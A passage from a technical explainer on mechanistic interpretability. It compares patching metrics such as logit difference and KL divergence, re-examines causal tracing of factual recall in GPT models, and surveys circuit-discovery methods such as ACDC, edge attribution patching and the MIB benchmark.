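Log probability distorts effects at the other end of the scale, where the probability is close to 1. If "Mary" and "John" are the only plausible answers, raising the probability of "Mary" from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the logit difference but only 0.009 to the log probability. Heimersheim and Nanda show both kinds of distortion in GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The right answer's rank jumps around layer 15 and barely changes elsewhere. A modest rise in logit difference around layer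 17 appears as a sharp jump in probability, after which log probability and probability level off.

These distortions matter most when a researcher is still looking for components, because partial effects are then the main evidence. Accuracy can be a good metric for a finished circuit, since the researcher may want to know whether the model gets the answer right.

### The case for KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence for automated searches because a search can push a circuit's logit difference above the full model's. For example, removing the negative name movers improves a circuit's performance on IOI but makes it behave less like GPT-2 small. Some of the smaller circuits in their experiments reached logit differences above 15.

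Conmy and colleagues found that the search was unstable when it aimed to match the model's own logit difference instead of maximizing it. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the model's was 3.55. A head that raises the logit difference brings the circuit closer to the model's value when the circuit is below it, but the search discards the same head when the circuit is above it. The result therefore depends on the order in which the search tests the edges.

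KL divergence is zero only when the two output distributions are identical, and it counts deviations in either direction. It also applies to any next-token task, because it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer.

Conmy and colleagues measured how well each metric recovered the edges of published circuits. The scores below summarise recovery over a range of circuit sizes, and 1 is perfect. Each cell gives the score with KL divergence first, then the score with the task's own metric, which is logit difference for IOI and docstring completion, and probability difference for Greater-Than.

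| Search method | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 / 0.589 | 0.853 / 0.461 | 0.982 / 0.972 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.823 / 0.707 | 0.806 / 0.812 | 0.937 / 0.942 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.789 / 0.836 | 0.693 / 0.706 | 0.805 / 0.821 |

ACDC does much better on IOI with KL divergence than with logit difference. The gap is even larger on Greater-Than, but the comparison there is with probability difference, so it is evidence against that metric rather than logit difference. The case for KL divergence is much weaker with other methods. Head importance scoring did slightly better with the task's metric on all three tasks, and subnetwork probing did so on two. The IOI experiments also used only 50 prompts from a single template. Conmy and colleagues say that the variation between tasks rules out general conclusions about the best method, though they call KL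 divergence the least flawed metric they tried.

Searching with a low KL divergence threshold doesn't guarantee a circuit that performs the task. On docstring completion, one search using KL divergence returned 34 edges that closely matched the published circuit. That circuit's mean logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it favoured a wrong argument name. A search using logit difference kept 98 edges, and the resulting circuit had a mean logit difference of 0.32. This larger circuit also had a lower KL divergence, at 0.67 against 1.2, although the extra edges may account for that.

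### The case for logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference because it excludes components that promote every name equally, like the head in the worked example. Heimersheim and Nanda add that each component contributes a fixed amount to the logit difference, apart from the final normalisation, because the residual stream is a sum. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name therefore raises the logit difference by 1 regardless of the other components, whereas its effect on probability would depend on the starting probability.

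They consider KL divergence a good metric for comparing whole outputs, but point out that it also measures differences the researcher may not care about. In the IOI task, an attention head that changes the balance between "the" and "a" can affect KL divergence without affecting the choice of name.

The two sides also report different results for harmful heads because they used different rules for selecting components. Using logit difference, ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold, while Zhang and Nanda found both. ACDC keeps an edge only if removing it makes the metric worse, and removing a harmful head improves the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda counted large effects in either direction.

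Conmy and colleagues tried changing ACDC's rule to keep every edge whose removal substantially changed the logit difference in either direction, but recovery on IOI was worse than with ordinary logit difference. ACDC found the negative name movers when it used KL divergence, but only after the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.0575 to about 0.004. The resulting circuit had 443 edges and included several heads, such as 9.2 and 11.11, that Wang and colleagues had not described.

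Much of this dispute arises because the metrics suit different tasks. Logit difference is the better default for finding which heads affect a particular choice. For pruning a whole model with ACDC, KL divergence has performed better on IOI, and it keeps the search from rewarding a circuit that outperforms the model.

### When KL divergence fails numerically

Rounding can make the calculated KL divergence infinite. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) got infinite values with Pythia-160M because the formula divides by probabilities, and some were so small that they rounded to exactly zero in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. They reported differences in logits and probabilities instead, and said that their experiments with KL divergence did not lead to qualitatively different conclusions.

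One way to avoid infinite values is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses for attention heads. It takes the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then averages the results. The average distribution is above zero wherever either distribution is, so the result is always finite, and it can't exceed ln 2, about 0.693. Like any bounded metric, it becomes less sensitive near its limit.

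Rounding causes a less visible error when the divergence is very small. In the worked example, the two names contribute −0.19 to the KL divergence and the other tokens contribute +0.31, which leaves 0.12. When a patch barely changes the output, the positive and negative parts almost cancel, and rounding errors can be larger than what remains. The computed value may even be negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be.

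In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in circuit discovery with PyTorch. They counted an edge's score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off. The last two columns show how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges the standard calculation identified correctly.

| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit | Top 1,000 correct, 32-bit | Top 1,000 correct, 16-bit |
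|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 70% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 38% |

At the default 32-bit precision, numerical errors affect scores below about one millionth. They can change which minor edges pass a very low threshold, but thresholds like those Conmy and colleagues use are thousands of times higher, so the errors probably don't affect the usual 32-bit circuits. At 16 bits, the ranking of important edges can be badly wrong. The results for GPT-2 medium suggest that the problem may be worse in larger models because their individual edges have smaller effects.

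Setting negative scores to zero hides the error without correcting it. Yang and colleagues instead calculate the divergence directly from the logits, using a rearranged formula whose terms are never negative. This removed all the errors at 32 bits and nearly all at 16 bits. It should also avoid the infinite values, because tokens whose probabilities have rounded to zero still have distinct logits.

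### Reporting several metrics together

Once the model has run, calculating another metric takes almost no extra compute. Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating many, and they trust logit difference most when the results conflict. A sensible minimum is the logit difference, the separate logits and log probabilities of the right and wrong answers, and the KL divergence from the clean output. For a finished circuit, accuracy is also worth adding. Papers that report KL divergence should also state the numerical precision and whether they calculated it from logits or probabilities.

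When metrics disagree, the pattern often suggests what the patch did:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Probability and KL divergence change, but logit difference does not | The component promotes or suppresses both answers |
| Logit difference rises, but the right answer's log probability falls | The patch suppresses the wrong answer or damages the model |
| Logit difference changes, but probability barely moves | The probability is already close to 0 or 1 |
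| KL divergence changes, but both answers keep their probabilities | Probability has moved among the other tokens |
| Accuracy jumps, but logit difference changes little | The two answers were nearly tied |

These checks work best on individual prompts, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. The choice of metric can also change where a behaviour appears to be located, as it does for factual recall.

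## Factual recall in middle layers, examined again

One of the best-known results from activation patching is that GPT-style models recall facts in their middle MLP layers. Kevin Meng and colleagues reported this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, based on experiments with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang and Nanda later repeated the experiment and varied the corruption, the metric and the number of layers patched together, and each change affected a different part of the claim.

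### The original experiment

Meng and colleagues used a method they called causal tracing on 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, restored some clean activations, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. That probability averaged 27.0% on the clean prompts, and the noise lowered it by 18.6 percentage points.

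Restoring the residual stream at a single layer and token helped considerably, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15 for the last subject token. But restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect. The team therefore used sliding window patching, restoring ten neighbouring layers at once and moving this window through the model. At the last subject token, the effect for MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points, with the window covering layers 13 to 22, while attention layers reached only 1.6 points.

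Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers look up properties of the subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

They also checked whether the result depended on the kind of noise, trying uniform noise, noise matched to the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, and noise that also covered the word after the subject. The same pattern appeared each time, but none of these tests replaced the subject with another real one. Some individual facts didn't follow the pattern. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

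### Replacing the subject

For token replacement, Zhang and Nanda used their 145 matched pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", whose answers are Paris and Kyoto. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They ran the noise experiment on the same facts, so the choice of facts can't explain the difference between the two methods.

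Restoring windows of five MLP layers at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 when the input was corrupted with noise. With token replacement there was hardly any peak, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement. GPT-2 large, a smaller model in the same family, also showed a sharper peak under noise.

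Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, as it seemed to do on the IOI task. They did not test other possible explanations. Noise removes even the information two landmarks share, which patching between them can't reveal. Token replacement also gives the model good evidence for a competing answer, and restoring five layers may not be enough to outweigh it.

Zhang and Nanda warn that noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but they don't say that it did here. Their experiment shows that the middle layers stand out from the rest much less when the corrupted prompt contains a real subject. This doesn't mean that these layers are irrelevant to factual recall, but it is a serious problem for a claim about localisation, which depends on some layers mattering much more than others.

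### The last token of the subject

The original claim is also about position, namely that recall happens at the last token of the subject's name. To test this, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers at every token, added up the effects across all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the last token had the larger total.

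| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token clearly dominates when the metric is probability, but with logit difference its lead is small under token replacement and disappears under noise. In GPT-J, too, the last token had more weight when the metric was probability.

Part of the reason may be that probability exaggerates large effects when the answer starts out unlikely. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1%, and restoring one token adds 2 to its logit while restoring another adds 4. The second effect is twice the first in logits, but the probability rises to about 7% in the first case and 36% in the second, so the second gain in probability is nearly six times as large.

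The table also shows that token replacement weakens only part of the original claim. It flattens the peak across layers, but it gives the last subject token a larger share of the effect than noise does on every metric.

### One layer or several

When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time under noise, they found only a weak peak at layer 15. To test whether the effect of restoring a window of layers is just the sum of these small effects, they compared restoring each window's layers together with the total from restoring them separately. In the original setting, which used noise corruption and measured probability, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across other combinations of corruption and metric, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak.

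There are two possible explanations for why restoring several adjacent layers together can have a larger effect than restoring them one at a time. First, the window may block corrupted information. If a researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still reads a mostly corrupted residual stream and may write something that counteracts the restored output. Restoring both layers prevents this. Second, several layers may jointly perform an important step, such as greatly boosting the right answer, that none of them can perform alone.

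Measuring the effect in probability can add to the excess even if the layers contribute independently to the logit. In the example above, two layers that each add 2 to the logit would separately raise the probability by about 6 points, or 12 in total. Together they add 4 to the logit and raise the probability by about 35 points. This can't be the whole explanation if the excess also appears with logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda's summary of their results implies.

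A result from patching a window of layers supports a claim about the window as a whole. The peak at layer 17 in the original study means that restoring layers 13 to 22 together, about a fifth of the model, had a large effect. It doesn't show that layer 17 matters more than layer 14. Neighbouring windows of ten layers also share nine of them, which smooths the curve and can make scattered effects look like one broad peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

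### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A model can complete a fact correctly without having memorised it, for example by guessing that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts from the original study's dataset that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. They judged that the model had probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

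They then built separate prompt sets for different kinds of prediction and repeated the causal tracing with the original settings. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL, with 1,000 examples of each kind. Results from two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

| Kind of prediction | How the team identified it | Where restoration mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | correct and consistent across rewordings, with a well-known subject and no obvious shortcut | middle MLP layers at the last subject token |
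| Shortcut | consistent answers about invented subjects | no position stood out |
| Guess | a plausible answer that did not recur across rewordings | late layers at the last token of the prompt |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences with no fact to complete | late layers at the last token of the prompt |

The familiar peak appeared clearly only for exact recall. This supports the original account, because the middle layers mattered most when the model had probably memorised the answer. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, shortcuts and guesses in roughly equal numbers, the average showed the same peak, even though two thirds of the examples came from groups that lacked it. An average trace can therefore suggest a mechanism that most of the prompts don't use.

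The team found that their sorting filters missed some shortcuts and that results within each group varied with how probable the answer was. They also corrupted the subjects only with noise, so the exact-recall peak might be weaker under token replacement.

Rewording a prompt can also move the peak for a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced "Paris" in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". They chose a handful of examples to demonstrate a software tool, so these figures don't show how common such shifts are.

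### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts in the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats part of an MLP layer as a lookup table. It takes the activation at the last subject token as the key and changes the layer's weights so that this key retrieves a new value. For instance, editing the Space Needle's entry makes the model place it in Paris. Averaged over many facts, edits around layer 18, close to the tracing peak, carried over best to reworded prompts. The team took this to confirm that the middle layers store facts.

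In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the match also holds for individual facts, for example whether layer 13 is a better place to edit a fact if tracing locates it there. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J using noise and windows of five MLP layers, then edited each fact at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

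The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that editing methods usually change, yet edits to the usual layers still worked.

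One weakness of this test is that ROME succeeded at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset. They also tried three more editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

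The average and fact-by-fact results are compatible because middle layers can be good places to edit in general even if a fact's own trace doesn't help choose among them. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing measures where a run of the model carries information about the answer, while editing depends on where a change can override that information. They don't regard the tracing results as invalid, and they credit the method with revealing the role of the last subject token. Successful editing is weak evidence for where a model stores a fact, because an edit can work in many places. Hase and colleagues corrupted the input only with noise, so traces based on token replacement might predict editing success better.

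Some editing methods still rely on tracing. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extended ROME to many facts at once, used tracing to identify the layers to change. *Moir* (2026) edits the six consecutive layers with the largest combined tracing effect. In one of its models, Qwen3, the peak tracing effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

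### Tracing in newer models

Recent studies have found similar sites in newer models, though often with the original settings. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used those settings (noise, windows and probability) on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, early-to-middle MLP layers mattered at the last subject token, although the diffusion models had weaker and broader peaks. A gradient-based method and a test that disabled MLP layers pointed to the same region, so the evidence doesn't rest on noise and windows alone. The best layers for editing overlapped with this region but didn't match it exactly, and Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing the edits directly.

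*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, and found early MLP and attention sites across the entity's tokens in every language model it tested. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) kept noise corruption but measured logit difference instead of probability.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, changed the experiment more fundamentally by looking for a small set of layers that could process the subject and still give the right answer, rather than for the layers with the largest effect. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and replaced each subject with another real one of the same type and length. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the replacement was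 Bill Gates.

Their search has two steps:

1. They take the subject's representation after a given layer and copy it into all later layers, so that the model can't process it further. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the search. On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.
2. They then pass Merkel's representation through only some of the layers up to that point and give the skipped layers activations from the Gates prompt. At each step they skip as many layers as they can without losing the answer.

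On average, the remaining path contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. It skipped at least one intermediate layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different working path for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

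Such redundancy could explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. If recalling a fact requires several processing steps, an edit may succeed by changing any of them, wherever the model stores the information. Hochman and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it with edits.

The locations of the alternative paths also depend on the replacement value. When the team gave skipped layers the subject's most recent representation instead of activations from the other prompt, the alternatives in Llama ended around layer 18 instead of 14, though their length barely changed. The experiment shows that these deeper paths can produce the answer after patching, but it remains unclear whether the model uses them in ordinary recall.

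## Scoring edges and setting the size of a circuit

Patching can show that a few components matter without showing which connections, or edges, make up a circuit. To get a circuit, a researcher has to score every edge and then decide how many to keep. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so researchers use software for both steps, and the software's settings affect which edges are kept.

### Removing one edge at a time

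ACDC, the search algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole model and prunes it:

1. It sorts the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
2. At each node, it takes one incoming edge and replaces that edge's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt.
3. It measures how much further this moves the output from the full model's output, usually by KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise ACDC restores the edge and keeps it.
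4. It repeats this for the node's other incoming edges, then moves on to the next node.

In symbols, ACDC removes an edge if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it at that point in the search, $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The comparison is with $H$, not the full model, so every decision depends on the earlier ones.

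Suppose three edges, A, B and C, feed the output, and A and B carry nearly the same information. Corrupting A alone raises the KL divergence by 0.02, corrupting B alone raises it by 0.03, and corrupting both raises it by 0.30. Corrupting C always adds 0.05. The table shows which edges ACDC keeps.

| Threshold | Testing A, then B, then C | Testing B, then A, then C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
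| 0.025 | B, C | B, C |
| 0.04 | B, C | A, C |
| 0.06 | B | A |

At a threshold of 0.04, A and B act like the inputs of an OR gate, so ACDC keeps only the one it tests second. At 0.025, the order makes no difference, because removing B raises the divergence by slightly more than the threshold even while A is present. At 0.06, the two orders give circuits with no edge in common. The final divergence is then 0.07 or 0.08, which exceeds the threshold because ACDC applies it to the increase from each removal, not to the total.

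Conmy and colleagues normally tested edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. On a task of continuing repeated sequences, they got better results by testing heads from lowest to highest. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect either order to be better in general.

The threshold made a large difference on docstring completion. At 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges, and the circuit's mean logit difference was 0.58, slightly above the full model's 0.48. At 0.095, it kept only 34 edges, and the circuit favoured a wrong argument name on average. On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads. All nine were among the 26 in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, but the other 17 were missing.

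ACDC also needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. One search on IOI took eight minutes on a single GPU, while searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Searching a larger model takes longer because it has many more edges and each run is slower.

### Estimating every edge from a gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ by multiplying a difference in activations by a gradient:

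$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $h_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the metric. The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes with the input to $v$. If the clean activation is 2 units higher than the corrupted one and the metric rises by 0.3 per unit, the edge's score is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges.

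The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly between the two activations. It fails when the model saturates (further changes in an activation no longer affect the output). Suppose the metric equals an activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. Using the gradient at the corrupted activation would give a score of 3.

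EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, reduces this error with integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and clean ones. Wu and colleagues give a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial h_v}, \qquad x^k = x' + \frac{k}{K}(x - x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted inputs and $K$ is the number of steps. In the saturation example, suppose the activation rises evenly with the input and $K = 5$. The activation is then 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, and the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the edge scores 1.2, much closer to the true effect of 1. EAP-IG weights all steps equally, whereas CEAP, a variant by Wu and colleagues, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step.

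*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared two versions of EAP-IG. EAP-IG-inputs blends the clean and corrupted token embeddings, and the model computes everything else from the blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model one layer at a time, so the number of passes grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps. With five steps, a 32-layer model needs roughly 160 passes instead of five.

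The choice of metric also matters. Syed and colleagues could not use KL divergence with EAP because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been ablated. Its gradient there is also zero, so every edge would score 0. They used logit difference and other task metrics instead. Averaging the gradient over intermediate inputs avoids the problem, since the outputs for those inputs generally differ from the clean one.

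### Interactions that single-edge scores miss

Even an exact measurement of each edge's effect can be misleading if one edge can compensate for another. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case inside attention heads. A head turns its raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose it gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and copies the same information from both. Suppressing one score moves its weight to the other token, so the output stays the same unless both scores are suppressed.

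Edin and colleagues show that gradients also miss these scores. If $s_j$ is the weight on token $j$, and $g_j$ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, the gradient with respect to the raw score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output logit. When the tokens with large weights contribute equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero for all of them and the gradient almost vanishes. The team found cases close to this in every input they checked.

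Their method, GIM, keeps the EAP formula but changes how it computes the gradient. It spreads the attention weights more evenly during the backward pass, so that tokens with different contributions keep the gradient from vanishing. It also holds the LayerNorm scaling fixed, which removes the kind of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found there. Finally, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same activation. For example, suppose an activation of 3 produces factors of 12 and 15. Setting the activation to zero reduces their product by 180, but the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 360 because it counts the activation's effect through each factor in full. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is crude, since a component may affect one factor more than the other.

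### Turning scores into a circuit

Once every edge has a score, the simplest rule is to keep the top $n$. A researcher can rank the edges by signed score, which favours edges that help with the task, or by absolute score, which also includes strongly harmful ones. Suppose a model has three edges with scores of +3, −2 and +1, and that these scores equal the edges' true effects, which add up. The full model then scores 2. If $n = 2$, the signed ranking keeps +3 and +1, so the circuit scores 4, twice the full model's score. The absolute ranking keeps +3 and −2, so the circuit scores 1.

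The highest-scoring edges don't always form a connected circuit. An edge can score highly even if nothing in the circuit leads into it or out of it, so it can't carry information from the input to the output. Wu and colleagues prune edges that have no parent or no child in the circuit, so the final circuit can be slightly smaller than its target size. Mueller and colleagues describe a greedy alternative that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far. This keeps every edge connected to the output, but it can pass over an important early edge until the edges after it are in place. They needed the greedy rule for only one of their methods and otherwise took the highest-scoring edges.

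Researchers can also set a target for performance instead of size. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, sorts the edges by score and uses binary search to find the smallest top-scoring set that reaches the target. Binary search is reliable only if larger circuits always perform better. If some edges are harmful, adding them can lower performance, and the search may miss a smaller circuit that also reaches the target.

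Learned-mask methods, such as Edge Pruning, Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) and the subnetwork probing that Conmy and colleagues tested, combine scoring and selection. They give each component or edge an adjustable value that controls how much of its clean activation gets through, then train all the values together. The loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{difference from the full model} + \lambda \times \text{size of the circuit}$$

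After training, the researcher rounds the values to get a circuit or uses them as scores. Because training adjusts the values together, these methods can account for interactions between edges. The researcher still has to choose the circuit's size, because a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. Mueller and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ for UGS, from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$, and chose $10^{-3}$. Conmy and colleagues ran subnetwork probing with $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 250.

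### Faithfulness at different sizes

A KL divergence threshold, a number of edges and a value of $\lambda$ are not comparable, so two methods at their default settings may produce circuits of very different sizes. Even when the circuits are the same size, which method does better can depend on that size. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits from two hypothetical methods, where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

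| Share of edges kept | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Method Q is better at 1% and method P is better at 5%. At 20%, the better method depends on what the circuit is for, because Q's circuit performs the task better than the model does, while P's matches the model. A study that reported only one row could favour either method, depending on the row.

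Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), to avoid relying on one size. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, with fixed corrupted prompts for each. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. For a circuit $C$ and full model $N$, MIB defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

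where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 3 in the full model, −1 with everything ablated and 2 in the circuit, faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75.

MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

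$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. If faithfulness is 1.2 at every size, CPR is 1.2 and CMD is 0.2; if it is 0.8, CPR is 0.8 and CMD is still 0.2. Outperforming the model therefore improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD as much as falling short by the same amount.

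Both scores give small circuits very little weight, because they weight each range of sizes by the share of edges it spans. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges get four fifths of the weight in each score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly above that would have a CMD of only 0.02. The 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for Greater-Than contains about 0.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small. A very low CMD therefore doesn't show that a method finds good circuits at the sizes people can study by hand.

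### Which methods score best

Mueller and colleagues used signed scores to select edges for CPR and absolute scores for CMD. The table averages their public test results over the 11 combinations of model and task they evaluated. Methods use activations from the corrupted prompt unless the table specifies means. The information flow routes method scores edges by how similar one node's output is to the next node's input, without ablation.

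| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of nodes, with integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG-inputs ranks first on both scores, but its lead is much clearer on CPR than on CMD, where plain EAP is nearly as good despite the problem with saturation. The node method does badly partly because MIB counts a whole node as all its outgoing edges, so circuits made of nodes can't be as sparse. Mean ablation scores low partly because MIB evaluates circuits with activations from the corrupted prompt, which favours methods that also search with them.

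Measuring every edge's effect exactly was too slow for most of the models, and it wasn't always better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it did better than the gradient methods, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30. In Qwen-2.5, its CMD on the same task was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest it may have done worse there because they used fewer prompts to save time, and because effects measured one edge at a time don't predict what happens when many edges change together.

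They also trained a small model to perform IOI with a known circuit, which let them check the edges directly. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. EAP-IG-activations did best, at 0.81, while EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71 and plain EAP 0.73. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that the method with the best faithfulness scores isn't necessarily the best at recovering the right edges.

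### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

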